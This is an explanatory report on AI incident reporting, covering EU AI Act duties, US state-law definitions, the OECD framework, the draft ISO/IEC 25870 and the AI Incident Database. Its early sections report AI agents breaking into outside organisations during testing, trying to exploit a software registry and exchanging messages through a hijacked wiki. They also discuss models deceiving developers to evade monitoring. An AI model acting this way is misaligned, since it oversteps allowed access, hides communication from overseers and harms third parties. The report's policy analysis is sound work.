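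In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The first conclusion is plausible because the incident involved a released model. The argument for an exemption would be much stronger if a later incident involved only an unreleased model. Such an exemption would leave an awkward gap, because developers often test their most capable models with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

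Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, gives two views on whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as having been put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Its position makes sense as policy, since the harm to people is no smaller because the model was still in testing, but it is less certain that the wording of the exemption allows it.

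OpenAI's other incidents show how much discretion companies have in practice. In September 2026, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that the company had filed no formal report about an incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May, partly by trying to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that the company could not confirm the attempted exploitation. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

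Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had not notified the AI Office about a German-language wiki that its agents had used to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, but would not say when. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay".

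### The Commission's response

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing, both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office considered these documents insufficient and had sent formal requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

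*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the Commission's follow-up questions about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. An organisation following ISO/IEC 27035 would ask itself similar questions in the learn lessons phase, but here a regulator can insist on answers.

By 6 December 2026 the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and it has not found that either company broke the law. The investigations may not concern incident reporting, since people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk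 assessment during internal research.

### "Critical safety incidents" in US state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident", which all three define identically. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. None of these three categories covers the Hugging Face incident.

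The remaining category requires no injury or damage. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to produce it and show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena doubt that the incident met all of these conditions. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or may only have used every available means to solve the task. The condition about the test's purpose was arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to show, because the financial damage was limited.

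A company would need a thorough investigation to settle these points, but reports are partly meant to prompt such investigations. Arnold and Llerena would instead base the duty on whether the government or the public learns something new about risk from an event. They would include model theft and loss of control even when no harm follows. This test would easily have covered the Hugging Face incident. However, "something new" is also open to interpretation, and they accept that regulators would need the power to refine it.

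The state laws also require little more than a date and a short summary. The EU's Code requires far more detail, which gives the AI Office a better chance of understanding what went wrong, but also gives companies more reason to decide that an incident falls below the reporting threshold.

### A short notice or a full analysis

At the NIST workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warned against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. Its presentation, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), also cautioned governments against treating reporting duties as a substitute for the ability to respond to incidents.

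The second warning is sound, since reporting an incident does not by itself contain it. The first is a good argument against demanding a root cause within days, but not against requiring an early notice. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where fast reporting would interfere with the response, the law could require only a simple notice at first and a fuller report after the company has resolved the incident. The EU already allows something similar by accepting incomplete first reports.

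OpenAI's timeline suggests that early notice is feasible. The company announced its part in the intrusion on 21 July, the day after discovering it. The Code's five-day deadline, counted from the discovery, would have been 25 July.

An earlier report might have been more valuable. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July over the compromise of one of its internal systems. If the compromise was a serious cybersecurity breach, and the Act covers internal testing, OpenAI would have had to report it by 10 July, the day before the models began breaking into Hugging Face.

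## Shared records of AI incidents

Suppose three hospitals use the same AI model to rank patients for callbacks, and each notices that older patients have moved down the list. One hospital records the problem as a software fault, another as a complaint and the third as a danger to patients. Only one records the model's version. Each record works well enough within its own hospital, but anyone comparing the three would struggle to see that they describe the same fault. To learn from one another's incidents, the hospitals need reports with the same fields, filled in the same way.

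The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared several public records of AI incidents in a 2024 report. According to CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, data from the three that are meant to cover AI harms in general is hard to compare because each has its own definitions and categories.

### The OECD framework

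The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, published a common format for reporting AI incidents in 2025. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) argue that countries should agree on a common format before they build their reporting systems, because aligning the systems later would be costly.

Under the OECD's definition, an AI incident occurs when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The definition covers four kinds of harm that resemble those in the EU AI Act, but it does not require an injury or disruption to be serious, and it adds breaches of labour and intellectual property rights and harm to communities. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to one of the same harms. The faulty callback list is a hazard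 if a nurse spots it before anyone uses it, but the hospital has had an incident if a patient deteriorates while waiting.

Perset and colleagues collected 88 candidate fields, which the OECD calls criteria, from four sources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, an OECD portal on product recalls, the OECD's own AI Incidents Monitor and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that filled gaps. The resulting 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, fall into eight groups.

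| Group | Mandatory criteria | Optional criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (9) | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; submitter; supporting material | Date; country; name and version of the system; developer or deployer |
| Harm details (4) | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet (3) | None | People affected; effects on human rights; related AI principles |
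| Economic context (4) | None | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input (1) | None | Link to training data |
| AI model (3) | None | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output (2) | None | Task; level of autonomy |
| Other information (3) | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

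Surprisingly, the date and the name of the system are optional. This makes reporting easier for a patient who doesn't know which company supplied the model. But if all three hospitals filled in only the mandatory fields, an analyst might still not realise that they had the same fault. Perset and colleagues allow other reporting systems to make more fields mandatory. An authority that collects reports from companies should require the date and the version, which a company can normally find out.

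The OECD's format has a field for how the AI system relates to the incident, which is more useful than a simple question about cause. The submitter can choose several answers, including direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, overreliance and human error. Failure to act covers a fraud detector that misses a suspicious payment, and overreliance covers a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion without checking it. The format can also record incidents that users cause by mistake, some of which the European Commission's draft guidance would exclude.

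### The draft standard ISO/IEC 25870

In spring 2025 the OECD asked SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, to turn the OECD's framework into an international standard, and SC 42 agreed. *ISO/IEC NP 25870*, a notice of the proposal from the British standards body BSI, warns that without an international standard, countries might develop incompatible formats as they begin to make reporting compulsory. It also says that a report need not prove that the AI system caused the harm, which is for the appropriate authority to investigate.

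The draft defines an AI incident as an "event associated with an AI system that results or can result in harm", and a note adds that this includes near misses. The nurse who caught the faulty list in time would therefore report an incident under the draft standard but a hazard under the OECD framework. Anyone combining data from the two would have to separate actual from potential harm before counting incidents.

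In May 2026 the draft of ISO/IEC 25870 had 36 data elements, seven more than the OECD framework. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* lists five categories: administrative information, incident information, AI system information, incident analysis and other. Incident information, which covers the harm, is the largest. Garris, who edits the draft, intends it to remain compatible with the OECD framework. The drafters have also compared the draft with the forms and databases that regulators use for medical devices and unsafe consumer products.

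The target publication date is 19 October 2027. ISO registered the project in July 2025. In June 2026 its project page still listed stage 20.00, the working draft, and the project does not appear to have advanced since. A committee draft and two further drafts normally come before publication, so the number of data elements could change.

Garris also names five matters that the standard will not cover. ISO/IEC 27035 deals with all five inside an organisation, but only law or policy can settle them between organisations.

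| Matter that ISO/IEC 25870 leaves open | Inside an organisation, under ISO/IEC 27035 | Between organisations |
|---|---|---|
| When to report | Criteria that the organisation sets in the plan and prepare phase | A legal threshold and deadline |
| Who reports | Staff report events, and the coordinator writes the incident report | The party that the law names, such as the provider under Article 73 of the AI Act |
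| To whom | The point of contact, who passes reports to the coordinator | A regulator or another body that the government chooses |
| How to design and run the system | The organisation's own procedures, log and register | Public rules on checking, storing and sharing reports |
| Who owns the system | The organisation, through its incident management team | A regulator, an independent agency or a charity |

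The two standards could work together, but little suggests that the drafters planned this. Garris names three ISO/IEC standards on AI risk and management as the basis for the draft's approach to risk, and lists two cybersecurity resources that the drafters analysed. Neither list includes ISO/IEC 27035. A hospital would probably need to add fields to its incident report, such as the model's version and level of autonomy, so that it could later copy them into an outside report.

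### How the AI Incident Database works

The AI Incident Database already collects reports from around the world, ahead of a standard for doing so. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, started it. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) traces it back to a "humble spreadsheet" in 2018. It opened to the public in November 2020 (AI Incident Database, *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff*, 2022). The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, runs it with McGregor as executive director. Only two current incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton, are named in AI Incident Database's *About*.

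In the AI Incident Database, an AI incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts an event as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power would count, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually would not. The database therefore contains little evidence about built-in safeguards that worked.

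Anyone can submit a source, such as a news article or court filing. An editor checks the details against the original and looks for an existing record of the same event. If one exists, the editor attaches the source to it as another report. A later lawsuit or recall doesn't create a second incident.

For a new event, the editor creates a numbered incident, chooses its date and writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters. The editor also tags the system, its developer, its deployer and the people harmed. In this database, the deployer can be a company or a criminal who used the system. Editors must not guess the developer from an output's style or a product's popularity, and they do not decide whether an allegation is true.

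More detailed classification has not kept up with the number of incidents. CSET's scheme sorts incidents by type of harm, and a second scheme covers the system's goals, methods and technical failures. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, counted 214 incidents classified under the CSET scheme and 188 under the second, when the database had just over 750. The second scheme separates known causes from potential ones, which is useful when the only source is a newspaper report.

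Language models may be able to do more of this work. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses them to classify the database's reports under five schemes. It also describes a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers.

### What the counts can show

By May 2026 the database had 6,173 reports, about four for each incident. The editors added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, which took the incident numbering to 1618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). They had added 108 in the three months to the end of January.

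This 37% increase does not show that AI became more dangerous. If people used AI 50% more in the later period, incidents per use would have fallen by about 9%. Nobody knows the real figure for use across all kinds of AI. McGregor compares the problem to road safety, where crash counts mean little without the miles travelled. Self-driving cars can have more crashes in total while becoming safer per mile.

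The count also depends on how active individual contributors are. Atherton alone has contributed 902 new incidents, while the next named person on the AI Incident Database's list has contributed 93. The monthly count could therefore rise because one editor was busier, even if AI systems had become no less safe.

Atherton and McGregor expect the database to contain too many incidents from rich countries, famous companies and English-language news. Harm inside private organisations or in routine administration is more likely to be missing. Harm from the callback model is an example, because a patient who waits too long for a call has no obvious reason to suspect an AI system, and a journalist has no obvious reason to investigate.

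Incidents also vary greatly in size. The database has a single entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. A minor car crash can also be a single entry. Paeth and colleagues describe how hard it is to choose between one entry for the whole scandal and one for each family.

In early December 2026, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, roughly twelve times the number in the AI Incident Database. The two totals measure different things because the monitor processes news automatically and includes hazards. The OECD also found that incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news, but the volume of AI news measures journalists' attention, not the use of AI.

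The database is much better evidence that a particular kind of harm can happen than that it can't. A hospital preparing its incident plan could search it for medical systems that gave some patients too little priority, and add any cases it finds to its exercises. But the hospital should not treat an empty search as evidence that its system is safe.

### A sample record

Incident 1067 concerns FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Some of its customers sold investors their claims for repayment, and a fraudster exploited that market. The record below uses details from the AI Incident Database and classifies the type of harm and the AI system's role under the OECD framework.

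| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title (reworded) | Alleged fraud against companies buying FTX claims, reportedly carried out with AI-generated identities |
| Date | 18 February 2025 |
| Description | An individual or group allegedly posed as FTX claimants on video calls, using altered faces and forged identity documents |
| AI system | Face-modification tools, product unknown |
| Role of the AI system | Intentional misuse |
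| Type and amount of harm | Economic; more than $5.6 million |
| Harmed parties | Two companies that bought claims |
| Supporting material | Six reports |

Another company that buys claims could learn from this record that a video call is not enough to prove identity. If the same fraudster contacted that company, the record would be much less useful to its incident responders. They would want to know which tool the fraudster used, whether the video had any visible flaws, which accounts received the money and how the victims discovered the fraud. The six reports might answer some of these questions, but the two victims' logs and call recordings would be better evidence.

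The OECD framework has optional fields for the action taken and the steps to reproduce an incident, which would help responders. But publishing the exact steps of a successful fraud could also help others repeat it, so some of this information is better shared in confidence.

### Public and confidential reporting

CSET proposes three ways of reporting to an outside body. The law would require organisations to report certain incidents. Individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, with clear guidance. Members of the public, journalists and watchdogs could also send in what CSET calls citizen reports. The AI Incident Database depends largely on this last group. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents and recommend safety measures, much as transport accident investigators do.

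In a later publication, CSET set out standard contents for a mandatory report, including technical data, the severity of the harm and the circumstances. It also recommended them as a guide for voluntary and citizen reports. This is sensible because a patient's complaint and a supplier's report about the same model would then share some fields.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, reviews incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries. It finds that a single system rarely succeeds both at helping people learn from incidents and at holding companies accountable. For example, a pilot who expects a fine for admitting a mistake has good reason not to report it.

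American aviation has a separate system for voluntary reports. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs it and removes the names from reports. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

Confidential reporting is especially useful for near misses, which rarely reach the news. A hospital study cited by Wei and Heim found that 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A database built mainly from press reports would miss nearly all the harmless incidents.

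However, the aviation model has not worked everywhere. NASA also runs a confidential system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because these companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. McGregor adds that data about malfunctions can become evidence in a product liability case. So few companies develop the most capable models that removing a company's name from a report might not conceal its identity.

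A voluntary confidential system would probably attract more reports from individual engineers, and from hospitals and other users of AI, than from the companies that develop it. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) proposes combining a compulsory federal repository with a channel that removes the names of engineers and whistleblowers. Reporting would still need to be compulsory for severe harm, because the companies with the most to lose from a report are the least likely to submit one voluntarily.

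The public database would remain useful alongside both. Outsiders can compare a confidential system's published totals with incidents that journalists and victims have already made public, even though they cannot check the system itself for missing cases.
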